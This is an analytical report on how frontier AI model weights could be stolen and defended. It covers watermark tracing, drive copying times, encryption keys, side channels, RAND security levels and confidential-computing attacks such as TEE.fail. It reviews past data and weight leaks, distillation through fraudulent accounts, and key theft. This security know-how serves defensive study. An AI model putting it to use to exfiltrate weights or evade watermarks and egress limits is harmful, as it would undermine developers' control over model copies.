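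### Tracing a stolen copy

If a theft succeeds anyway, the developer will want to know which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that can differ from copy to copy. It holds 128 bits, enough to record when the developer made the copy and which data center or server received it.

Their software adds error-correcting bits to this message and spreads the result over randomly chosen weights, changing each one slightly. It also steers the changes away from the direction ordinary training would push the weights, so later training disturbs the mark less. The process took a tenth of a second on one AI chip.

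The mark survived a mild test in which Brown and colleagues trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3 percent of the stored bits flipped, and the error correction recovered the message perfectly. They marked only one layer and assumed that the others would behave similarly.

They did not test whether the watermark survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. They also report no test on compressed weights, which is a serious gap because the thief they describe would compress the weights. They repaired their compressed Qwen2-1.5B by training it on a billion tokens, over 800 times as much training as they tested the watermark against. An insider might find the watermark easier to remove than a hacker would, since someone who can read two copies with different watermarks can compare them.

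A watermark is also useless until the developer gets hold of the stolen weights. If the thief publishes them, the developer can read the mark and check who had access to that server on that day, but the developer has nothing to examine if a state runs the model in secret. Being traced should therefore worry an employee who plans to leak or sell the weights much more than a foreign hacker, who may be out of the police's reach even if identified.

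## Can the weights be carried out on a drive?

A person who carries a drive out of the building bypasses every limit on network traffic. The size of the weights then affects only how much storage the thief needs and how long the copying takes, and neither is much of an obstacle. Shops sell pocket-sized solid-state drives that hold several terabytes, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte or more.

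Copying 2 TB takes about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, a speed that a good portable drive can reach. The table gives times for Kimi K3 at that speed, at a tenth of it (roughly the speed of a memory card) and at five times it (the speed of a fast drive installed in a server).

| Copy of Kimi K3 | 100 megabytes per second | 1 gigabyte per second | 5 gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 GB (2.25 bits per weight) | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
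| 1.56 TB (published file) | 4.3 hours | 26 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5.6 TB (16 bits per weight) | 16 hours | 93 minutes | 19 minutes |

Real copies would often take longer, because many cheap drives slow down partway through a large file and the computer may read the weights more slowly than the drive can write them. But a thief with a drive has a lot of time to spare compared with one using the network. If the developer caps network traffic at 5 percent of the published file per year, sending out 800 GB would take ten years. Compression, which a remote attacker may depend on, would save someone with a portable drive about 13 minutes and leave them with a worse model.

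### Standing next to a machine

Getting weights that the thief can read is harder than carrying them out. If the developer encrypts stored weights, as RAND advises, a discarded disk or one pulled from a server contains only scrambled data. RAND lists discarded disks as an easy, low-risk source for thieves when nobody has wiped or shredded them.

A running model has to hold its weights in usable form in the memory of the AI chips. The largest chips hold roughly 200 to 300 GB each, so the published version of Kimi K3 needs at least six of them. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so someone who unplugs a chip and walks out with it gets none of the weights.

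RAND nevertheless warns that encryption alone can't keep out an attacker with physical access. An intruder can turn one visit into lasting access by leaving behind, for example, a device that records passwords or software that waits for an authorized user to open the data. But unless the intruder can come back with a drive, the weights still have to leave over the network, where their size is again a problem.

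Encryption also splits the theft into two parts, because the encrypted weights are useless without their key. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, 25 billion times less than an 800 GB copy of the weights, so no practical egress limit would stop it. A technician who can remove an encrypted disk and a hacker who can steal its key could therefore get usable weights by working together, which neither could do alone. This is a good reason to keep the key inside hardware that never releases it, as RAND recommends at SL4.

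### Leaks through power, sound and radio

Computers leak information through side channels such as their power use, heat, sound and radio emissions. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights this way, because the weights are very large and side channels carry little data.

A side channel that carried 1,000 bits per second would take about 200 years to leak an 800 GB copy of the weights, but a quarter of a second to leak a 256-bit decryption key. RAND makes the same point about keys, and cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from a computer in another room using equipment that cost $3,000. A thief with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

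Side channels were among the topics on which RAND's experts disagreed most. At SL4, RAND asks only for protection from the simplest such attacks, for example by keeping the machines away from windows and thin shared walls. SL5 adds measures such as random noise and time delays on outside connections. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues would also shield the rooms against radio signals and filter the power supply.

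### Who a drive helps

An employee in an office has a login but usually works far from the machines that hold the weights. To use a portable drive, the employee would first have to copy all the weights across the internal network to a computer with a working port. Internal networks can be very fast, so the rules on copying are likely to be a bigger obstacle than size. A researcher who already has the weights on a laptop wouldn't need a drive, but even at SL2, RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops.

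A data center technician can touch the machines and may have a routine reason to carry parts out, but normally can't decrypt the data on them. The size of the weights favors the technician over a hacker only if the technician can get around the encryption or has an accomplice who can supply the key.

Physical theft isn't always insider theft, because a burglar needs no authorized access. The physical attacks RAND lists include impersonating staff, breaking in and armed raids. RAND cites more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved a physical element, though that category may be broader than RAND's own. Physical crime is riskier than hacking for the person who commits it, but RAND points out that a capable organization can hire local criminals anonymously and face almost no risk itself.

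A burglar is also the only physical thief for whom a few minutes of copying could matter. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those for US government rooms that hold secret intelligence. Guards there must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in locked containers. At 1 gigabyte per second, a burglar could copy 300 GB in 5 minutes and 900 GB in 15. Larger weights therefore make guards slightly more likely to arrive before the copying is finished, unless the burglar takes the storage drives instead.

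A state that seizes the site can stay as long as it likes. RAND thinks a military takeover would not be too difficult for a state's forces, though it would carry enormous costs and probably provoke retaliation. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect the weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations at home.

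Encryption gives a developer some defense even after a seizure. Destroying a 32-byte key immediately makes every disk that depends on it unreadable, whereas overwriting terabytes takes time. At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, so that nobody could force an employee to restore it. But encrypting the disks doesn't protect the weights if soldiers capture a running machine, because the weights are already decrypted in its memory. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response.

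### Guarding the doors and the ports

RAND's physical measures get much stricter from SL3 to SL5.

| Level | People | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly | Routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, such as monthly; USB ports that reject unapproved devices |
| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that neither one person nor a pair can get in without further approval; a record of every entry | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the machines; USB ports removed or filled with epoxy; no unnecessary wireless parts |
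| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone | Frequent inspections, such as weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables; at most 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any means |

SL3 requires the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, to run physical security. SL4 also rules out any cloud service that doesn't keep the developer's hardware in at least a separate room. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 storage rules.

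Most of these measures would protect a small file just as well, but SL5's rule on storage media depends on the size of the weights. When someone has approval to take data out of the isolated network, RAND wants the medium to hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, which is about 16 GB for Kimi K3's published file. A list of passwords would fit easily, but an 800 GB copy of the weights would need more than 50 of these media. Size therefore makes the weights harder to carry out by hand, provided that the developer controls which media people can use.

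The monthly cap of 50 GB would still let 800 GB leave in 16 months. The yearly total of 600 GB is 38 percent of Kimi K3's published file, far more than the 5 percent a year that SL4 allows over network connections. SL5 keeps the network limit, so most of the extra allowance is for physical media. Several people must review and approve each removal, and RAND expects removals to be rare. These reviews would probably do more to stop a theft than the cap.

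Searching people is less reliable than controlling the machines. The isolated room that RAND's SL3 offers researchers works only if they can't carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND acknowledges that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying digital technology. A terabyte memory card is already easy to overlook, but a thief can't use it if no machine in the room has a working port.

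Thiergart and colleagues would put a small chamber with two interlocking doors at every entrance and exit, to stop people from following each other through. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting, including equipment vendors' technicians, would need a constant escort. These rules would make theft by a lone technician very difficult, but the escorts would be expensive because a large data center needs frequent repairs. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company without government help can vet people well enough to keep out a state's recruits.

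### Protecting the weights while a chip uses them

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the people who run the machine. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the operating system never receives. It also issues a signed statement of which software is running (attestation). A developer can check this statement before sending the machine the key to the weights.

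Nvidia has extended this protection from the main processor to its AI chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), its Blackwell chips encrypt their links to the processor and to each other, and the weights stay protected in the chips' own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the previous generation, the H100, encrypted neither its memory nor the direct links between chips. Blackwell was supposed to fix both, but at the time no cloud company offered it in protected mode, so the fix was hard to evaluate.

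RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND requires it at SL4 when it is available, provided it withstands physical attacks. The versions for AI chips did not at the time, and physical attacks are still the weak point. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against someone who opens a chip's package to probe the memory inside. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that the threat models of commercial AI chips excluded physical attacks.

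In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the main processors that Nvidia's protection relies on. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot. The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of both TEE.fail and a related attack, and says a fix requires hardware changes.

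The TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these included, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. TEE.fail doesn't read the weights from an AI chip, whose memory is inside its package. But someone with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A developer who trusted attestation alone might then send that machine the key to the weights. The thief's first target is again a small secret, which the size of the weights doesn't protect.

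The security writer Schneier (2025) describes TEE.fail in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* as a cheap attack that takes three minutes but requires both physical access and control of the operating system. He objects to the idea that needing physical access makes the attack less serious, because these protections are supposed to guard against physical access. Intel, however, said in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

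*TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded cloud data centers are more resistant to these attacks, because the attacker has to install the device in the machine. This helps against outsiders but much less against the cloud company's own staff, who can get near the machines and may already control some of their software.

### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

The size of the weights gives a developer very little protection from its own cloud provider. If the provider itself decided to steal them, it could bring in as many drives as it needed or, where it runs the network equipment, lift the egress limit.

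The blog post that called a company's weights at most as secure as its computing providers also accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that Anthropic's weights were in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, and that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take them. With unlimited access to a running machine, a competent team could probably succeed. The critic estimated only a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, but the policy had promised protection from such teams regardless of how likely they were to try.

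Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment but couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee first argued that the scenario was outside the policy because the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", who could include people at a partner company. The critic answered that nearly everyone else took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the policy would exclude 50 to 100 people under the narrow meaning and 2,000 to 3,000 under the wide one.

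The employee then clarified that the excluded insiders were people with authorized access to the weights. Partner staff who could physically reach the machines but lacked that authorization were among the attackers Anthropic's protections should stop. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

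The policy's wording is ambiguous, because a technician with a badge for the server room arguably has access to "systems that process model weights". The employee didn't know why Anthropic had defined sophisticated insiders this way.

One commenter in the discussion said that Amazon's system gives its own operators no way to read customers' data, whatever their privileges, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Someone in the room with a server does not necessarily have access to the data on it. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and pointed to a paper in which Anthropic itself set out what a provider would need to change. Another commenter thought the critic had not shown that guards, monitoring and other controls would fail to compensate for hardware weaknesses.

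TEE.fail supports the critic's view of the hardware, although the research did not involve taking a model's weights from an AI chip. The commenters who trusted the providers' controls have a stronger case when the thief is a lone technician, who has to avoid cameras and colleagues and may lack the control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires. An executive at the cloud company could have the cameras turned off and give a team as much time with a machine as it needed. Anthropic's assurance is therefore easier to believe for a theft by a dishonest technician than for one ordered by the cloud company.

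## What do past thefts of large data and model weights show?

People have taken terabytes of data from intelligence agencies and large companies, both on drives and over networks. In most well-documented cases, they took documents, software or films rather than model weights. The largest reported volumes tend to be the least certain, because police may know only how much data they seized, and criminals can claim to have stolen any amount.

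### Two insiders at American intelligence agencies

Harold Martin, a contractor at several US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), took classified material home for about 20 years. In August 2016, investigators found six boxes of paper and dozens of computers, external drives, discs and USB sticks. The US government estimated that the devices held "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information" (*Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing*, 2016).

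Investigators seized 50 terabytes of data from Martin, which may be very different from the amount he stole. When prosecutors gave the figure, the government still had to work out where the files had come from and which were classified. The dozens of seized computers and drives probably also held a lot of ordinary software and personal files. News coverage soon dropped the distinction. Lawfare's *Kaspersky Helps the NSA* quotes a Washington Post report that prosecutors accused Martin of taking home at least 50 TB.

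Martin later admitted to stealing material from the late 1990s until August 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice described the material only as a "vast quantity" in *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Willful Retention*. The total could be higher than the amount seized, since investigators found evidence that he had online storage accounts.

Even 50 TB over 20 years averages only about 7 GB a day. At that pace, copying 800 GB of model weights would take almost four months. Martin's method also suited documents better than it would weights. Part of a document archive is still useful, but a model missing half its layers doesn't work, so a thief who takes weights a little at a time gains almost nothing until the copy is nearly complete.

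The CIA lost a large amount of data much faster. Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the agency and had been an administrator of one of the servers that held them. In April 2016, managers caught him restoring privileges they had revoked. They warned him and removed developers' administrator rights, but he had secretly left an administrator session open. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*, he used that session on April 20, after his colleagues had left the office, to break into the backups, copy the whole archive of his group's tools and delete hundreds of log files. By May 5, he had sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped the computer's drives.

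The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that between 180 GB and 34 TB of data was stolen. The range is so wide because nobody had monitored what users did on the network that held the data.

The prosecutors' timeline suggests that the real amount was well below 34 TB. At 100 megabytes per second, a hard disk would take almost four days to store 34 TB, but only half an hour to store 180 GB. Sending 34 TB in the 15 days before Schulte wiped his drives would have required a steady 210 megabits per second, and he was using Tor, which hides a sender's location and is much slower than an ordinary connection. The transfer speed limits only how much WikiLeaks received, since Schulte may have copied more than he sent.

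The Justice Department's account doesn't cover how the files got from the office to his home. He probably used a removable drive, since the CIA found that the network had no effective controls on removable media. If so, an egress limit at the agency would have made no difference, because the only slow part of the theft was the upload from his home, where the CIA wasn't watching.

### The folder that WikiLeaks probably didn't get

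The CIA's investigators also made a rare judgment that size had helped protect data. A folder called Gold, which took up several terabytes, held the final versions of all the group's tools and source code. WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of what it had, but the CIA concluded with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, partly because the folder's size "made it harder to export".

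The CIA's two other reasons were that Gold was better protected than the rest of the network, and that WikiLeaks had published older code from elsewhere even though the versions in Gold were newer and easier to use in an attack. It's therefore hard to tell how much the size contributed to its conclusion. The investigators described their conclusions about the scope of the loss as "educated assumptions".

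The size of the data could plausibly have mattered on the night of the theft. If Gold was 3 TB, copying it at 100 megabytes per second would have taken over eight hours, and the thief had to finish and cover his tracks before anybody noticed. Copying it to a good modern portable drive could take 50 minutes.

If the folder's size did prevent its theft, it stopped an insider with administrator powers, which would count against the argument that size mainly hinders outsiders. Schulte could avoid using the agency's outbound connection, but he still had limited time at the machine.

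### Thefts over a network

The best-known large theft by remote attackers is the 2014 breach of the film studio Sony Pictures, which the US government attributed to North Korea. The attackers tricked employees into revealing passwords and eventually obtained those of a senior IT employee, which gave them access to the whole network (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, *The Hacking of Sony Pictures*, 2021). They kept their upload speeds low and took terabytes of data over months without anyone noticing the transfers among the studio's own film and video traffic.

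Nobody has established exactly how much data the attackers took. Flashpoint, a security company, describes an email exchange in which they said they had taken "over a dozen terabytes". According to press reports at the time, they also claimed to have taken about 100 TB.

The evidence that a theft took place is much firmer. An FBI agent wrote in a criminal complaint, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, that the attackers had posted online long lists of files from hundreds of Sony's servers. They also released financial records and several films, including *Annie*, which Sony confirmed was genuine and had not yet reached theaters. The lists show how much data the attackers could reach, but the attackers could have copied far less.

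Sony's logs show that someone using a North Korean internet address scanned one of its web servers on September 22, 2014. The attackers announced themselves 63 days later, on November 24. If they took 12 TB in that time, they averaged about 190 GB a day, or 18 megabits per second. At that rate, stealing an 800 GB copy of a model would take just over four days. If they took 100 TB, they averaged 1.6 TB a day.

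Large transfers of stolen data are easier to hide at a film studio than at most companies, because its staff routinely send huge files. An AI service that produces video would offer a thief similar cover.

Ransomware groups, which steal or lock up data and demand payment, often claim to have taken more than a terabyte. In April 2025, the group Interlock claimed to have taken about 1.5 TB from DaVita, an American kidney dialysis provider. DaVita said the intruders were in its systems from March 24 to April 12. If Interlock's figure is right, it took an average of about 80 GB a day. But such groups have a reason to exaggerate, because they make money by frightening their victims.

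### How the victims found out

In all four cases, the victim learned of the theft from something the thief did other than moving the data.

| Case | Amount | How the data left | Time from first theft or break-in to discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | 50 TB seized; amount stolen unknown | Martin carried it home | About 20 years | Messages from a Twitter account |
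| CIA hacking tools | 180 GB to 34 TB, by the CIA's estimate | Probably a drive, then a home internet connection | Almost 11 months | WikiLeaks' announcement |
| Sony Pictures | Terabytes; the attackers claimed 12 TB or more | Network | About two months | The attackers' threats on employees' screens |
| DaVita | 1.5 TB, by the attackers' claim | Network | 19 days | Ransomware that locked part of the network |

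According to Fortune (2019), security researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian company that the US government distrusted, worked out that Martin was behind a Twitter account called HAL999999999 and tipped off the NSA. The FBI then used the account's messages to obtain a search warrant. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, said people had assumed that closer scrutiny inside the government had caught Martin.

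The CIA discovered the loss of its files because they were published. The agency's investigators wrote that if Schulte had given them to a foreign state that kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on systems of this kind.

The table includes only thefts that defenses failed to stop, so it can't show how often large transfers go unnoticed. If an alarm stops a thief after 20 GB, a theft that might have reached a terabyte is too small to be included.

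The defenses in the two best-described cases were also poor. Users of the CIA network shared administrator passwords and could reach old data indefinitely. Sony didn't require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and kept sensitive and ordinary files on the same servers. Months before the attack, auditors found that studio employees, rather than the company's security team, were monitoring a firewall and 100 computers. Neither organization appears to have had a strict limit on how much data could leave, so these thefts don't test the main defense developers have built around the size of weights.

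### Model weights that leaked

Outsiders have obtained private model weights several times, but the files were much smaller than those of a current frontier model.

In October 2022, NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. Its image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. By the company's account, the theft was remote, but it is weak evidence about the theft of large files. The image generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, an open model with about a billion parameters, so a full copy took up around 4 GB.

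In February 2023, Meta announced four language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four. The models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The person who posted the link may have been an approved researcher or received a copy from one.

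In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. The upload included several versions at reduced precision, the largest about 50 GB.

| Leaked model | Size | Kimi K3's published file is larger by a factor of |
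|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model (2022) | About 4 GB | 390 |
| LLaMA, largest model (2023) | 130 GB | 12 |
| LLaMA, all four models (2023) | 235 GB | 7 |
| miqu, largest version (2024) | About 50 GB | 31 |

The LLaMA and miqu leaks support the idea that people with authorized access are a serious risk, but they don't show that size gave those people an advantage. Meta and Mistral had already deliberately sent the weights outside their own networks, so whoever leaked them didn't have to get a large file past the developer's egress limit or carry a drive past its guards. The leaks are better evidence about the risk of giving copies to other organizations, such as customers who run a model on their own machines.

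The miqu leak also shows that a reduced-precision copy can be worth leaking. The customer may have received the model in that form, so the leak doesn't show that thieves compress models to make them easier to move. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it once the file was public.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

A more recent case involved outside attackers and several companies' weights. In October 2026, attackers twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. "Secrets" here means passwords and digital keys.

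In that first breach, the attackers used stolen internal credentials. The second began at a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. On October 24, the attackers went from that company's systems to Fireworks' development machines and ran their own software there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach included tens of thousands of files (Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal).

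The phrase "incomplete models" could mean models still in training or fragments of finished ones. A Chinese report refers to unfinished model weights, which suggests the first meaning (杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Fireworks has not said how much data left its systems. Some of the models may have been small, because many companies train only a small add-on for an open model. At least one affected customer, the software company Notion, had used Fireworks to run open models.

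The investigators took much longer to work out what the attackers had reached than to detect them. By 杨's account, Fireworks detected and responded to the second intrusion on the day it happened. But in its first public notice, on October 9, the company said that only internal secrets were affected and that there was no sign of a leak of account or model data. It disclosed the access to models a month later. With such a delay, a developer of frontier models would not know for weeks whether a competitor or a foreign state had a copy.

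The attackers probably weren't after the weights, since Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. They still reached the weights, so it isn't safe to assume that only insiders can. But the case doesn't show whether they could have sent out a terabyte.

### Why counting cases doesn't give the odds

It's tempting to count the cases on each side and call the longer list the likelier route. That would work only if insider and remote thefts were equally likely to become public. Suppose $i$ insider thefts and $r$ remote thefts are publicly known, and that each kind becomes public with probability $p_i$ or $p_r$. The true ratio of remote to insider thefts is then roughly

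$$\frac{r/p_r}{i/p_i} = \frac{r}{i}\cdot\frac{p_i}{p_r}.$$

With two known cases of each kind, the ratio of insider to remote thefts depends on how likely each kind is to become public, and nobody has good estimates of those probabilities. If half of insider thefts become public but only a tenth of remote thefts do, remote thefts are five times as common. Swapping the two probabilities makes insider thefts five times as common.

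Whether a theft becomes public depends heavily on the thief's motive. People who want attention or money often reveal their thefts themselves, as with Schulte's files, the Sony attackers' threats and all three leaks of complete models. Spies try to keep theirs secret, whether they hack a network or recruit an employee. Martin, who apparently published nothing, went undiscovered for about two decades. The thefts that remain secret could therefore be mostly insider or mostly remote, and they probably include many of those that would worry a frontier developer most.

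Sometimes we know how much data was taken but not how. In 2015, an anonymous source began sending the files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm, to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Journalists published stories from them in 2016 as the Panama Papers. The volume, 2.6 TB, is unusually well established because the journalists had the files. The firm said that outsiders had hacked it, but the source has never explained publicly how they got the data. Adding this case to either list would increase that list's count by half.

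Even the classification of the Sony theft as remote rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. According to Steinberg and colleagues, US intelligence agencies said the attackers got the IT employee's credentials without willing help from an insider, but the agencies never published their proof.

Even a complete count of past thefts would be a poor guide to how frontier model weights might be stolen. The CIA's network had few controls on drives, which favored an insider, while Sony's network carried large media files, which favored a hacker. A developer that blocks USB ports but leaves outbound traffic open would be more exposed to hackers, and one that does the reverse would be more exposed to insiders. The largest leaked set of weights, LLaMA's 235 GB, is also less than a third of the 800 GB that a thief would probably need for a good copy of Kimi K3. Thieves have taken terabytes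 of data by both routes, but in each of those thefts a partial copy would still have been valuable.

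## Does size push thieves toward smaller targets?

Someone who wants a frontier model's capabilities could steal the methods its developer used to make it, steal a password or key, or train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. All of these involve much less data than the weights, so the argument from size holds only if a thief has to take the weights or at least a compressed copy of them. The sizes below are based on 1,000-token answers, 4 bytes per token, and 40 characters per line of code.

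| What the thief takes | Rough size | An 800 GB copy of the weights is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 16 million exchanges with a model | 64 GB | 12 |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 400,000 |
| Transcript of a one-hour meeting | 50 KB | 16 million |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | 25 billion |

Whether size pushes thieves toward these targets depends on what they are worth. Suppose an attempt on the weights succeeds with probability $p_w$, while a substitute works with probability $p_s$ and gives the thief a fraction $f$ of the weights' value. Leaving costs aside, the thief should prefer the substitute if

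$$f\,p_s > p_w.$$

If a substitute is worth half as much as the weights and an attempt to get it works 90 percent of the time, a thief who compares expected value will prefer it when the chance of stealing the weights is below 45 percent. An egress limit that cuts that chance from 60 percent to 5 therefore moves the thief to the substitute. If the chance was only 30 percent without a limit, the thief would have preferred the substitute anyway, and size made no difference. A well-funded state can also try both.

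### Methods that fit in a conversation

RAND's later report covers what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Large insights, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal. But the researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so insights have no natural "size defense". For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

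Training methods are also much harder to keep in one place than weights. A company can keep weights on servers and ban them from laptops, because people can use a model without holding its file. But researchers have to know a training method to use it, so it ends up in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the security level meant to stop the most capable states, they would also ban remote work on the most sensitive insights, restrict travel and provide living quarters on site.

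A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model, because it improves every model the thief trains afterward. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who gained a year's lead in methods could train an equally capable model with about a third of the computing power, though that would still be a lot. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

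The recorder hidden at OpenAI may have been part of an attempt to steal secrets of this kind, though nobody has proved it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors allege that an engineer put it behind a conference room television around September 28 and had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI staff found it about two days later.

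The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and faces trial in January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and OpenAI said it found no proof that the engineer took source code or customer data. In November, a judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, but prosecutors objected that their investigation was not complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

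Recorded speech is also small enough to carry out easily. At 16 kilobits per second, enough for intelligible speech, an hour of conversation takes up about 7 MB, so a cheap 32 GB memory card could hold more than 4,000 hours.

Outsiders can also reach the systems where staff discuss their work. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

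According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the exposed data included meeting notes, pay details and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the researchers had not accessed source code or model weights. Nothing public suggests that the messages contained research secrets, but an intruder who found such secrets in a company's chats could copy them quickly. A million 200-character messages take up 200 MB, about as much as five minutes of video.

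Smaller targets therefore help hackers more than insiders, because size hindered hackers much more than people who could carry out drives. Insiders still know things that nobody wrote down. They also know which documents matter, though a technician or cleaner who sees a whiteboard may not know whether its contents do. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most worried about leaks through people, including employees who talk carelessly. The report also adds former employees to RAND's list of risks, since a researcher who changes jobs can take a method along without copying a file.

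That evidence is expert judgment rather than a count of thefts. It comes mainly from a May 2025 workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. It supports the view that secrets favor insiders, but it can't show by how much.

### What a stolen key gives access to

The same experts thought exposed passwords and keys were among the few routes that even amateurs could use. What a thief gains depends on the kind of key.

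A thief with a decryption key still needs the encrypted file, and an egress limit slows the transfer of that file as much as it would an unencrypted one. A hacker with an employee's password faces the same limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies move weights between buildings on encrypted drives, and a thief with the decryption key could avoid the limit by intercepting a full set of those drives.

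Other keys let their holder use a model without having a copy. The contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April had such a key. The developer can cancel the key, watch what the thief does with it and keep the model's refusals in place. But for criminals who resell access to AI models, a working key is probably better than the weights, because they would need at least six of the largest AI chips just to run a stolen model as large as Kimi K3.

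Stealing keys mostly helps outsiders, because a remote attacker usually needs someone else's login, while an employee authorized to use the weights already has one.

### Distillation without a break-in

Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a company's model by opening customer accounts and asking it many questions, though this may violate the terms of service.

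Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was trying to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, and ways to avoid politically sensitive answers |
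| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That figure also helps in judging Brown and colleagues' model of weight theft, in which the thief has 200,000 accounts. With 20,000, the theft would take more than five years instead of 188 days.

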